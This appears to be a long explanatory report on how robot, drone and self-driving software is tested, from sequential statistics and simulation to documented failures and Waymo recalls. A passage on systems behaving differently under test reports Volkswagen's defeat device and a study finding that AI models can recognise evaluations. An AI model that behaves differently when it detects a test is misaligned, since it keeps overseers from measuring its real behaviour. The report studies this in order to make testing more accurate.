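The results and the stake ξ both lie between 0 and 1, and the method sets ξ from earlier results. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the score does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. The evaluators can therefore stop once it reaches 20. With a stake of 0.5, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the score by 1.5, and a pair in which only the old one succeeds halves it. Eight wins in a row would bring the score to 25.6 and end the comparison.

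A run can also receive partial credit, such as 0.9 for a robot that does everything except let go of the glass. On data from more than 4,500 physical runs and 2,000 simulated ones, the method needed up to 70 per cent fewer runs than fixed-size tests, and up to 50 per cent fewer than sequential tests that count only success and failure. Savings this large are more likely when the policies differ a lot. Early stopping also does little to help a developer show that failures are rare, because the zero-failure bound depends on the number of runs without a failure.

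### Runs that are not independent

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent, which is hard to arrange with a physical robot. In Arkhangelskiy's experiments, each run contains many placements that share a starting arrangement, the lighting and whatever state the policy has reached. He calculates margins of error using whole runs as the unit, because counting each placement separately would make the margins too narrow.

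The size of the effect depends on how similar the placements in one run are. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent results as n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ), where n is the total number of placements, m is the number in each run, and ρ is the correlation between placements in the same run. If the correlation is 0.5, the 200 results from twenty runs of ten placements give about as much information as 36 independent results.

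A robot in a factory or a restaurant starts each job with its workspace as the last job left it. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulation framework from the company Holiday Robotics, can simulate this. If jobs were independent, a policy that succeeds in 95 per cent of them would complete 20 in a row only 36 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds in 99 per cent would do so 82 per cent of the time. But a glass that the arm knocks over in the first job may be in its way for the next five. A test that resets the table before every run never produces this situation, so it may overstate how well the robot will do over a whole evening.

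CORE-RL keeps its simulated runs independent by drawing a new random starting state for each one. In a laboratory, motors warm up, gripper pads wear, and the sun moves across the room, so runs made close together share many conditions even after a careful reset. Runs spread over several days, rooms and robots provide more evidence than the same number in one afternoon.

### Searching for failures

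The failures of a learned controller cluster in regions, so a tester can use known failures to look for more. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) did this with four vision-language-action models in simulation. The robot had to pick up one of seven objects, such as an apple, a sponge or a drinks can, and each test scene specified the object, its position and its orientation.

Their program starts by choosing scenes as different as possible from those it has already tried. Once it has seen at least one success and one failure, it trains a small statistical model to predict which scenes will lead to a failure. In one version, it then generates a batch of random scenes, sorts them by how much they differ from earlier ones, and runs the first that the model expects to fail. It retrains the model after every run. The researchers gave each method 200 scenes and repeated the experiment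 ten times. The table compares the share of failures among randomly chosen scenes with the share under the best version of the search:

| Model | Random scenes | Search for failures | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 65.3% | 29.7 |
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 60.0% | 23.3 |
| π0 | 54.0% | 73.7% | 19.7 |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 97.5% | 2.2 |

For GR00T-N1.6, that means about 131 failures in 200 scenes instead of 71. Choosing scenes only for their variety gave a failure rate of 36.5 per cent, hardly better than choosing at random, so nearly all of the gain came from predicting where the failures were. The failures found by the search covered slightly more of the table than those from random scenes, so the search was not just finding the same failure repeatedly. OpenVLA failed so often that searching could add little.

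Kanwal and colleagues report that GR00T-N1.6's success rate fell from 64.4 to 34.7 per cent when the same policy was tested on harder scenes. The 65.3 per cent failure rate on those scenes does not measure how often the robot would fail in a real kitchen, because the search that found them deliberately ignores how often each scene arises. The search is a form of debug testing, useful for deciding what to train next.

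The experiment tested only one simple task, with policies that failed at least a third of the time. For a policy that fails once in 10,000 runs, the search would need about 10,000 runs to find the first failure and would have nothing to learn from until then.

### How policies fail on a physical arm

Yu and Qiu examined failures on a real robot, a cheap tabletop arm called the SO-101. They trained four policies with 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks, then ran every policy 20 times on every task, which made 320 runs. These are the successes out of 20:

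| Policy | Move a pen | Put a pen in a holder | Pack snacks into a box | Sort blocks by colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 15 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 14 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Wall-X | 19 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 19 | 13 | 11 | 2 |

Of the 181 failed runs, 171 involved an unstable grip, and 171 involved the arm repeating a movement without progress. In 130, the policy carried on as if an earlier step had worked, for example by moving an empty gripper to the box. Only 17 failed because of imprecise positioning. The paper says each failed run received only one label, but a run could show several of these problems at once, so the counts are better evidence of what went wrong than of why.

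The researchers counted 127 occasions on which a policy could have corrected itself, and only 19 led to a success. Most of these were with π0.5 and Wall-X. The cheap arm contributed to the failures because its motors are imprecise and its joints have some play. The same policies might do better on a better arm.

In each task the same software succeeded in some runs and failed in others, and engineers could not fix the bad grips by correcting a line of code. The remedies are more demonstrations, a different model or a better gripper, and each requires a new round of tests.

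### Automatic judges

Someone has to decide whether each of these runs succeeded. Watching hundreds of recordings is slow, so developers increasingly give each recording and its instruction to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes both images and text. They may then use its output as a test result or as a reward in further training.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public collections. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge recognises, so guessing scores 0.5. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four. A majority vote of the three best judges was only slightly better than the best one alone. The test did not include the strongest models available by late 2026, which may do better.

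The judges did well when they could tell the answer from which object had moved, but badly when it depended on contact. On assembly tasks, where a peg may stop just short of its hole, no judge scored above 0.60. The decisive detail can take up just a few dozen pixels. Cropping the recording to the relevant area raised the best judge's average by 2.3 percentage points.

When the evidence was unclear, judges tended to call the run a success. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple before reaching the bowl, which stayed empty, but the judge's written reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside it. Such errors are dangerous in a safety test because they hide failures. Suppose a judge recognises 94 per cent of successes but only 60 per cent of failures, a balanced accuracy of 0.77. A policy that succeeds in half its runs would then score 67 per cent.

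Published accuracy figures for judges can mislead as well. One specialised judge, RoboFAC-7B, had a reported accuracy of 80.6 per cent, but about 80 per cent of the recordings in that test were failures. On a balanced set of 60 recordings, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Developers should therefore check a judge against human verdicts on their own robot and tasks, and count missed failures and false alarms separately.

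### Why retraining calls for fresh tests

Suppose the engineers respond to the wine glasses by adding 200 demonstrations and continuing training. Training changes the parameters to reduce the error on the new examples, but the same parameters determine how the arm handles tumblers, cups and plates. Including the old demonstrations helps preserve the old behaviour but does not guarantee it. If engineers change one line of the stopping rule, they can at least work out which other parts of the program use it. After retraining, they have no comparable way to list what might have changed.

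In FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues compared five specialised judges with the general models they were trained from, using the same instructions and settings. All five scored lower on average than the original models, by between 0.002 and 0.088. For one judge, Guardian, the extra training raised the score from about 0.57 to 0.80 on the two collections published by its own developers, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.60 on the other eleven. If its developers had tested only on their own collections, they would have missed the decline.

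Something similar can happen to a controller. Abuelsamen cites experiments with simulated robot hands that play the piano. A policy trained on one song scored about 0.7 on it, where 1 means hitting every right key and no wrong ones. Policies trained on that song and others scored lower on it, and with 16 songs the score was almost zero. The researchers were training on more songs, not repairing an existing policy, but the song on which performance fell had not changed.

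Physical AI says that developers should validate new parameters before releasing them, and check on each robot that they are compatible before switching over. Small regressions take many runs to detect. By the formula above, detecting a drop in success on one task from 95 to 90 per cent takes about 435 runs of each version. For 50 tasks, that is 21,750 runs of the new version, or a month of continuous work for one arm at two minutes a run. Last month's results for the old version are a doubtful comparison because the laboratory may have changed since, so the engineers should rerun that version too.

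This also weakens the case for testing and fixing until the failures stop. Miller's limit on the failure rate assumed that engineers permanently remove each fault after its first failure. Retraining may shrink one region of wrong behaviour but enlarge another, and it can bring back old failures. Developers can rerun every past failure as a test after each retraining, which catches failures that return but not new ones.

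### Systems that behave differently under test

A test is also misleading if the system behaves differently because it is being tested. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully switched on the pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but a learned system could pick up the difference between testing and use without anyone intending it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reported that leading AI models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people. The study concerned text, and a model that can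 recognise a test does not necessarily act on it. A robot policy can also do better in the laboratory simply because the laboratory's table, cameras and lighting all appear in its training data. Testers can reduce this advantage by running the robot in rooms where nobody recorded a demonstration.

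## Can simulation find the rare failures that physical tests miss?

A physical robot arm that takes two minutes per run needs six weeks of continuous work to complete 30,000 runs. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) ran that many simulated attempts at picking up and placing objects in under 14 hours, on one computer with one graphics card. Simulation also avoids damage to real objects, and engineers can test how the arm behaves with a child in its way as often as they like without putting anyone at risk.

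Simulation is the obvious place to look for rare failures, but finding a failure is different from estimating how often it will happen. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) explains how the two are related. Researchers can measure what share of all possible driving scenarios is dangerous without knowing how likely each one is. To calculate the crash rate, they add up the same dangerous scenarios, weighting each by its probability.

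A robot that fails in many kinds of rare scene may fail less often than one that fails in a few common ones. Counting the kinds of scene where a robot fails can therefore mislead about how often it fails, just as counting software faults can mislead about reliability.

### Simulating only the hazard

Suppose that a child runs out from behind a pillar in one delivery out of 10,000, and that the restaurant robot hits the child in 1 per cent of those cases. If the robot never hits anyone in other circumstances, its collision rate is one in a million deliveries.

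The simplest way to estimate a collision rate of about one per million deliveries is to simulate ordinary deliveries at random and count the collisions. Chance variation in a count of rare events is roughly the square root of the count, so a standard error of 10 per cent requires about 100 collisions. That would take about 100 million deliveries, or 190 years of simulated driving at a minute each.

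The developer can instead put the child in every run. About 10,000 runs then produce 100 collisions, a 1 per cent collision rate when a child runs out. Multiplying this by the frequency of the hazard, one in 10,000, gives an overall rate of one in a million, with the same precision as before. The simulated driving now takes a week.

This is a simple case of importance sampling, which means simulating dangerous situations more often than they naturally arise and then correcting for the difference. In general, testers count each failure as P/q of a failure, where P is the natural probability of what happened in the run and q is its probability in the test. If the child has a natural probability of 0.0001 but appears in half of 20,000 simulated runs, each collision with the child counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002 collisions. A hundred such collisions add up to 0.02, and dividing by 20,000 gives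 one in a million again.

The runs without a child offer only a little protection against unexpected failures. Suppose the robot also hits somebody in one in a million ordinary deliveries, for an unrelated reason, so that its true collision rate is two in a million. The 10,000 runs without a child have only a 1 per cent chance of including such a collision. In 99 tests out of 100, the developer will estimate about half the true rate. In the remaining test, the unexpected collision counts as two, and the estimate is about 50 times too high. Statisticians call this method unbiased because it is right on average over many repetitions, but a developer usually runs the test once.

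Simulation also cannot measure how often children run out. If they run out in one delivery out of 3,000, the true collision rate is more than three times the estimate, and extra simulated runs won't correct the error. Measuring a frequency of one in 10,000 to within 10 per cent takes about a million real deliveries, but human waiters can make these because they carry food past the same pillars.

### Searching for the most likely failure

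When engineers don't know what the hazards are, they can use a program to search for them. Kim describes one such method, adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning (machine learning by trial and reward) to find the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure.

The program controls everything in the simulation except the robot, including where people step and when a sensor drops a reading. It receives a large reward for a collision. If there is no collision, its score is higher the closer the robot came to one. A run where the robot passes a guest at 5 centimetres therefore scores better than one where it passes at 80, and the program then tries variations of the near miss. This lets the program learn before it finds its first failure, which the search for failures in learned robot arms could not do.

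The program also loses points for improbable events. Suppose a collision can happen if a guest steps back (probability 1 in 100) just as the scanner misses a reading (1 in 1,000), a combined probability of 1 in 100,000. It can also happen if four guests independently step in front of the robot at the same moment, which has a probability of 1 in 100 million. The penalty steers the search towards the first, more likely collision.

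Without such a penalty, a search can return crashes that reveal little about the software. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to control the eight vehicles nearest a simulated self-driving car, and rewarded it only for crashes. In one resulting crash, three vehicles closed in on the car from different sides, and even a good human driver might not have escaped.

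Adaptive stress testing finds a likely route to failure, but it doesn't give the failure rate, because there may be many other routes. If it finds no failure, the software may be good, or the search may have stopped too early or used a poor measure of how close a run came to failure.

Companies have begun to use similar searches. *Surrealist*, a program first written to test drones, now generates difficult obstacle courses for ANYmal, a four-legged robot that inspects industrial sites. According to *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation based Testing* (2025), the program finds failures that manual testing often misses.

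### Traffic trained to test a car

Feng and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate a crash rate. They built simulated traffic from recordings of human driving, then trained the vehicles around the test car to make dangerous moves, such as cutting in, at selected moments. They reduced the weight of each crash in proportion to how much more likely the training had made the moves that led to it.

On a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, a simulated self-driving car crashed in 0.32 per cent of runs in the trained traffic, about 20,000 times as often as in natural traffic. After the correction, both kinds of traffic gave the same crash rate to within the margin of error, about 1.6 in ten million runs. The table shows how many runs it took to estimate the rate to within 30 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence:

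| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

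For the last two rows, a Lincoln sedan running open-source driving software drove on physical test tracks among virtual vehicles, which a computer synchronized with the sedan's movements.

The correction works badly if the simulator changes the traffic throughout a run. Suppose a nearby driver brakes hard in 1 per cent of a run's 600 moments, and the simulator doubles this to 2 per cent. A crash then counts as about 0.1 crashes in a typical run, which has 12 hard brakings, but as about 440 in a run with none. The estimate would depend heavily on a few runs that almost never occur.

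Feng and colleagues avoided this by letting the vehicles drive naturally except at selected moments. They also trained the network only on moments when a crash could soon follow, which removed 99.3 per cent of the data in one experiment.

Making crashes more frequent did not always improve the test. In one version of the training, the vehicles learned from the crashes that their own latest behaviour produced. Crashes became much more frequent, but tests in the resulting traffic underestimated the true crash rate, perhaps because the traffic kept producing some kinds of crash and neglected others.

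The evidence is strongest for the smaller speed-ups. For the 400-metre highway, the researchers ran 234 million tests in natural traffic and could compare the results directly. They could not check the result from 156 runs with a real car this way, because nobody could drive the 25 million runs needed. They calculated the margin of error from those 156 runs, so it would not account for a rare kind of crash that had not yet appeared.

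"Unbiased" here also means that the method produces the same result as simulating natural traffic. The simulation varied other vehicles' movements and the road layout, but not the weather, temporary roadworks or the other conditions that Feng and colleagues list as parts of a complete test.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), explain why such failures are hard to learn from as well as to measure. Driving involves many variables, and dangerous combinations of them are so rare that nearly all driving data contain almost no information about them. As a car becomes safer, these combinations become rarer still, which makes each further improvement harder.

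Their theorem concerns the estimate that a training program uses to adjust a neural network. If a share 10^−r of the data is dangerous, the estimate from all the data has at least 10^r times the variance of an estimate from the dangerous data alone. This assumes that the harmless data contribute nothing on average, and that single examples of both kinds produce adjustments of about the same size. If one example in 10,000 is dangerous, the factor is 10,000, the same as the saving from simulating only the child.

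Liu and Feng note that importance sampling can become very inefficient in complex scenes, for the reason the braking example illustrates. Many methods therefore handle only short scenes with a few other road users.

Another difficulty is that rare failures need not come from rare situations. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which more than 90 per cent of crashes involving self-driving cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If a car's failures are spread thinly over ordinary driving, testers have no particular hazard to simulate more often, and most of the saving disappears.

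Liu and colleagues combine importance sampling with a test like a human driving exam. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) lists 14 skills, such as coping with a car that cuts in, and runs each test case three times. Three runs are few for an unpredictable controller, because a car that fails a case 10 per cent of the time would still pass all three runs 73 per cent of the time.

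The second half of their framework, which uses trained traffic, also counts crashes between other vehicles. Hard braking may save the self-driving car but cause a collision behind it, and this would count as a success in a test that tracked only the self-driving car.

### Mapping the boundary between success and failure

Kim's study of robot arms used simulation to find the conditions under which success turns into failure. Each simulated run combined values of up to eight parameters, such as the object's weight, friction and centre of mass, and the number of obstacles nearby.

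In the first stage, Kim spread 20,000 runs evenly over the possible parameter values, half with a Franka arm and two-fingered gripper and half with a UR5e arm and suction gripper. The Franka succeeded in 33 per cent of its runs and the UR5e in 74 per cent. Kim then divided the range of each parameter into ten parts and looked for those in which the Franka succeeded between 30 and 70 per cent of the time. In the second stage, Kim did 10,000 more Franka runs in those parts, because little can be learned about the boundary between success and failure from runs that almost always succeed or almost always fail.

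Kim used the results to train a statistical model that predicts which runs will fail. Given a random failed run and a random successful one, the model trained on both stages rates the failed run as riskier 78 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the model trained on the first stage alone and 50 per cent for guessing. The gain is small, and it is unclear how much of it comes from choosing runs near the boundary, since the second stage also doubled the amount of data for the Franka.

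The results can still become operating rules. According to Kim's formula, the friction coefficient at which the Franka succeeds half the time is

(1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

for an object of m kilograms. That is 0.43 for 100 grams and 0.82 for a kilogram, although Kim's text gives 0.62 for a kilogram. A factory could respond by giving the gripper a rubber coating or limiting the weight of the objects.

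This search maps common failures. The hand-written controller failed two-thirds of the time on one of the arms. A controller good enough to release might have no range of any parameter in which it fails even 30 per cent of the time, so there would be nothing for the second stage to search. The first-stage runs cover all values evenly instead of following an operational profile, so their results are not failure rates for any real workplace. Kim has not yet checked the boundary on a physical arm.

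### Could simulation have caught real bugs?

Another way to judge simulation is to check whether simulated tests could have revealed bugs that engineers have already fixed. Timperley, Afzal and colleagues did this in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (2018) for ArduPilot, open-source autopilot software used in more than a million drones, planes, rovers and other vehicles. According to ArduPilot's *Simulation*, the autopilot in its simulator sends motor commands to a mathematical model of the vehicle, which returns the resulting position and speed.

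The researchers expected most real bugs to be hard to reproduce this way. They searched more than 29,000 recorded changes to the software, identified 228 bug fixes and worked out what it took to trigger each bug. A bug can appear in more than one row:

| What triggering or observing the bug required | Bugs out of 228 |
|---|---|
| Particular physical hardware | 10 |
| Several events at the same time | 13 |
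| Something in the surroundings, such as wind | 22 |
| Particular settings of the software | 81 |

Five of the ten bugs that required hardware were in code for a particular device, and that code does not run in simulation on an ordinary computer. Four others affected lights and sounds, so a more detailed simulator might have caught them. The last appeared only on hardware with little memory. Two of the bugs that depended on the surroundings required a person to throw the plane into the air.

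Many other bugs were easy to trigger. In one version of the software, a missing line of code made the command to release a parachute also start a motor test. Sending that command to a simulated drone on the ground revealed the bug, because the drone's motors became active. But the test worked only if the engineer had switched on the parachute feature. A million simulated flights with the standard settings would miss the 81 bugs that, like this one, depend on settings.

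The choice of test oracle also affects which bugs are found. Only six of the 228 bugs crashed the program or were likely to, while 205 changed how the vehicle behaved. Testers who look only for program crashes would miss nearly all of the 228.

These results support testing in simulation, but they probably make it look more effective than it is. The researchers mostly judged the bugs by reading the fixes, and ran the faulty software only in some cases. They also knew what each bug was, and reproducing a known failure is much easier than finding an unknown one. After the ExoMars lander crashed in October 2016, investigators reproduced the crash in simulation, but by then they knew which circumstances to recreate.

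The record of fixes also leaves out bugs that nobody noticed. Timperley and colleagues acknowledge that simple bugs may be easier to report and repair. *A study on software bugs in unmanned aircraft systems* examined ArduPilot and a similar autopilot, PX4, and used simulation to study bugs in the handling of sensor readings. It found that the projects' own records understated how often these bugs occurred and how much they mattered.

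Studies of ground robots had similar results to the ArduPilot counts. In 2017, Sotiropoulos and colleagues examined 33 bugs in academic software for outdoor navigation. LAAS, the French laboratory that did the work, reports in its summary *Software testing of stand-alone systems* that most of the faults did not require detailed simulation of physics.

The laboratory then helped test a farm robot called Oz in simulation and in the field at the same time. This was a better experiment because nobody chose the bugs in advance. Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues (2020) report that the simulated tests revealed most of the software problems found in the field, including the one that caused the majority of failures. The simulated tests also revealed a problem the field tests had missed, which the manufacturer confirmed. But some simulated failures would not have happened in the real world, and engineers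 can waste time trying to fix them.

### The sim-to-real gap

The bugs in these studies were mostly in hand-written software, which often uses a few measurements such as position and speed. A learned controller that uses camera images depends on many more details of the simulation, such as shadows, reflections and the texture of a table. It may also have learned movements that work only with one simulator's model of friction.

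Kim moved a controller, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, between two simulators. After training on demonstrations from the first simulator, the model succeeded there in 97.65 per cent of runs on a standard set of tasks. In the second, it failed in all 68 scenes, including 20 with ordinary objects and lighting, and its gripper missed the object every time. If a controller fails when the simulator changes, its score in either one is weak evidence of how it will perform in a restaurant.

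Kim rules out a faulty test set-up because a hand-written controller succeeded in all 68 scenes. That shows the arm could do the tasks, but probably not that the model received suitable images or that the software interpreted the model's commands correctly. The hand-written controller presumably took the objects' positions directly from the simulator. The scenes, objects and camera positions also differed, so the drop of nearly 98 points reflects more than the difference between the simulators.

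More encouragingly, Yang and colleagues report that scores on their simulated tasks correlate with scores on a real-world benchmark. The controllers they tested had trained only on data from real robots, so none could have learned to exploit quirks of the simulator. The best controller succeeded in 28 per cent of simulated runs, and GR00T N1.6 in 7 per cent. The correlation helps a developer choose between controllers, but it does not mean that the best one would succeed equally often on a real table. The simulated rate can also be too low. Kim cites *RoboArena*, a project that tests controllers on physical robots, for the argument that simulation-only rankings understate real performance.

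Simulated people are another source of error. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) finds that existing simulations misrepresent how drivers behave before a crash, how vehicles move and how common each kind of crash is. Its method uses records of real crashes to guide the simulated drivers. For robots that work near people, Eder's *Gaining Confidence in the Correctness of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* proposes giving simulated humans their own beliefs and goals, so that they react to the robot instead of following a script.

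The gap between simulation and reality is especially hard to measure for rare failures. Engineers can check a simulated success rate of 70 per cent with 50 physical runs, but checking a simulated failure rate of one in a million would take millions of physical runs, which is the testing they use simulation to avoid.

### Situations nobody modelled

A simulator contains only what its makers put into it. If the tray and the soup bowl are a single solid object in the simulation, the soup will not spill, however many deliveries are simulated. Adaptive stress testing can combine modelled events in ways nobody had thought of, but it cannot find a failure caused by a dog running under the robot if the simulation has no dogs.

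Suppose a simulator is exact except that it leaves out something that occurs in one real delivery in 1,000, and the robot fails in a tenth of those deliveries. A billion simulated deliveries without a failure would put the zero-failure bound on the failure rate at three in a billion, but the robot would fail once in 10,000 real deliveries.

Physical trials can reveal situations missing from the simulator sooner than they reveal failures, because an engineer can notice a new situation, such as an encounter with a dog, even if the robot handles it correctly. In 3,000 trial deliveries, the robot would most likely not fail at all, but the engineers would on average see three situations that the simulator lacks. They could then add those situations to the simulation and test each one thousands of times.

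## Which faults have surfaced after release?

Simulations and physical trials cover only the conditions that testers model, arrange or happen to encounter. A machine in service eventually encounters some conditions that the tests missed. After a serious failure, an official inquiry sometimes identifies the missed condition.

### Conditions the tests left out

The Patriot air-defence system uses software to predict where an incoming missile will be next, so that its radar can look there. On 25 February 1991, the radar of a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, looked in the wrong place for an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the auditing office of the US Congress, traced the failure to a tracking error that grew for as long as the system ran. The computer slightly shortened its clock readings when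 it converted them to another number format. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* gives clock errors of 0.0275 seconds after eight hours and 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in 0.3433 seconds. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and nobody had expected it to run continuously for that long. In an eight-hour test, the error would have been about a twelfth as large.

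Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. Its navigation units reused software from Ariane 4, including a routine that Ariane 5 did not need after lift-off. Ariane 5 built up much more horizontal speed early in its flight than Ariane 4, so one of the routine's values exceeded 32,767, the maximum for the 16-bit number meant to hold it. The unit shut itself down, as its specification required, and so did its identical backup. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that errors in specification and design had caused the loss, and that the extensive tests had not examined the navigation system adequately. According to BTW Media, a news site, the specification left out Ariane 5's flight path, and tests of the whole control system used simulated navigation outputs instead of the real units.

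The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. According to Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 reconstruction, based largely on official records, two of the overdoses happened at a Texas hospital after the operator typed the code for X-rays instead of electrons and corrected it within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The screen showed the correction, but the machine kept the much stronger beam it uses for X-rays, without the metal target that normally stands in its way. The manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the fault until they learned that they had to type quickly. An earlier model had the same fault, but separate hardware locks had kept it from harming anyone.

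The missing condition was rain when two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other in Oregon in December 2024. Federal accident investigators' records show that the drones' laser sensors gave false readings in the rain, so the software registered a landing and cut the motors in mid-air. A recent software change had made the sensors more susceptible to rain. Amazon had begun delivering parcels with this model in Arizona the month before, but these two drones were flying at a test site, so this fault surfaced in a much better place than the other three.

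Engineers could have triggered any of these faults with one well-chosen test, such as leaving the Patriot switched on for four days. As with the Pathfinder resets, a covering array would have helped only if somebody had first listed the relevant condition (running time, flight path, typing speed or rain) as an input.

### School buses

The best-documented recent cases come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. When a vehicle maker in the United States finds a safety defect, it has to file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. This counts as a recall even if the remedy is a software update and no car goes back to a workshop. Waymo filed five such reports in the year to November 2026:

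| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars could do | Remedy at or soon after filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Set off again while a school bus was still stopped with its lights flashing | Software update, completed 17 November 2025 |
| 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Slow down for a flooded lane without stopping | Limits on when and where the cars drive |
| 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | Drive at speed into freeway construction zones | Software update, completed 29 June, and operational changes |
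| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving | No freeway trips for passengers |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Move off after losing sight of an officer who had signalled them to stop | Software update, completed 6 November |

The three earlier filings do not describe the tests Waymo ran before releasing the software, so they cannot show whether Waymo left these situations out of its tests or tested them and saw nothing wrong.

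The school-bus fault arose from two features that each make sense. An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm when children get on or off, and other drivers must wait. One feature made Waymo's cars slow down or stop for the bus. The other kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In a release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users are about to do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, the software then sometimes calculated that a waiting Waymo car was in the bus's way and drove it on to clear the road.

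The feature for priority vehicles had been in earlier versions without causing this behaviour, so a change in one part of the software exposed a problem in another. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) cites NHTSA's figure that Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. Those miles all came before the August release, so they were no evidence about a fault that first appeared in it.

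The first known case was on 22 September 2025. In October, Waymo's engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in such events, and they updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

The citations span about seven weeks. NPR puts the fleet's mileage at two million miles a week, so there was roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. A test fleet that drove a million ordinary miles with the faulty release would have had about a 43 per cent chance of receiving no citation, although an attentive engineer might have noticed a violation that no police officer saw. Testers who staged encounters with school buses would probably have needed far fewer miles to find the fault, provided the staged bus led the software to make the same wrong prediction.

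Violations continued after the update. The school district in Austin, Texas, said Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district had asked the company to keep its cars off the road while pupils were getting on and off buses, and said Waymo refused.

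At least one later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils. It sent a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, lists six vehicles that passed the bus during that stop, five of them with human drivers.

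The software passed this test if the oracle is "the car asks for help when it is unsure, and follows the answer", but the software and the assistant together failed it if the oracle is "the car stays behind the line until the arms fold in". No change to the prediction method would have prevented this violation.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo completed the update. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and will also look for the causes of these later incidents. Koopman had already judged in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully address the issue. The update may still have helped. The faulty release was on the road for about nine weeks before the update was complete, while the period afterwards lasted almost a year, minus the school holidays. Even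 if the update had halved the rate of violations, most of them would probably still have happened in the longer period. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

### Floods and hand signals

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its sensors and software detected the water, but the car only slowed down before driving in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping on faster roads when the lane may be impassable.

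On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places where flooding on faster roads was more likely. The filing in May called this an interim remedy and said that Waymo was still developing the final one. Such a restriction lowers the failure rate by changing the operational profile. The fault stays in the software, but the cars should meet fewer situations that trigger it if the flood predictions are correct. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

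The hand-signal recall followed a collision on 8 May 2026, at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car news site's summary of the filing, says that an officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A car may normally enter an empty intersection, but not if an officer told it to wait five seconds earlier. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that Waymo started updating the cars in mid-September and finished on 6 November. The recall notice followed two weeks later.

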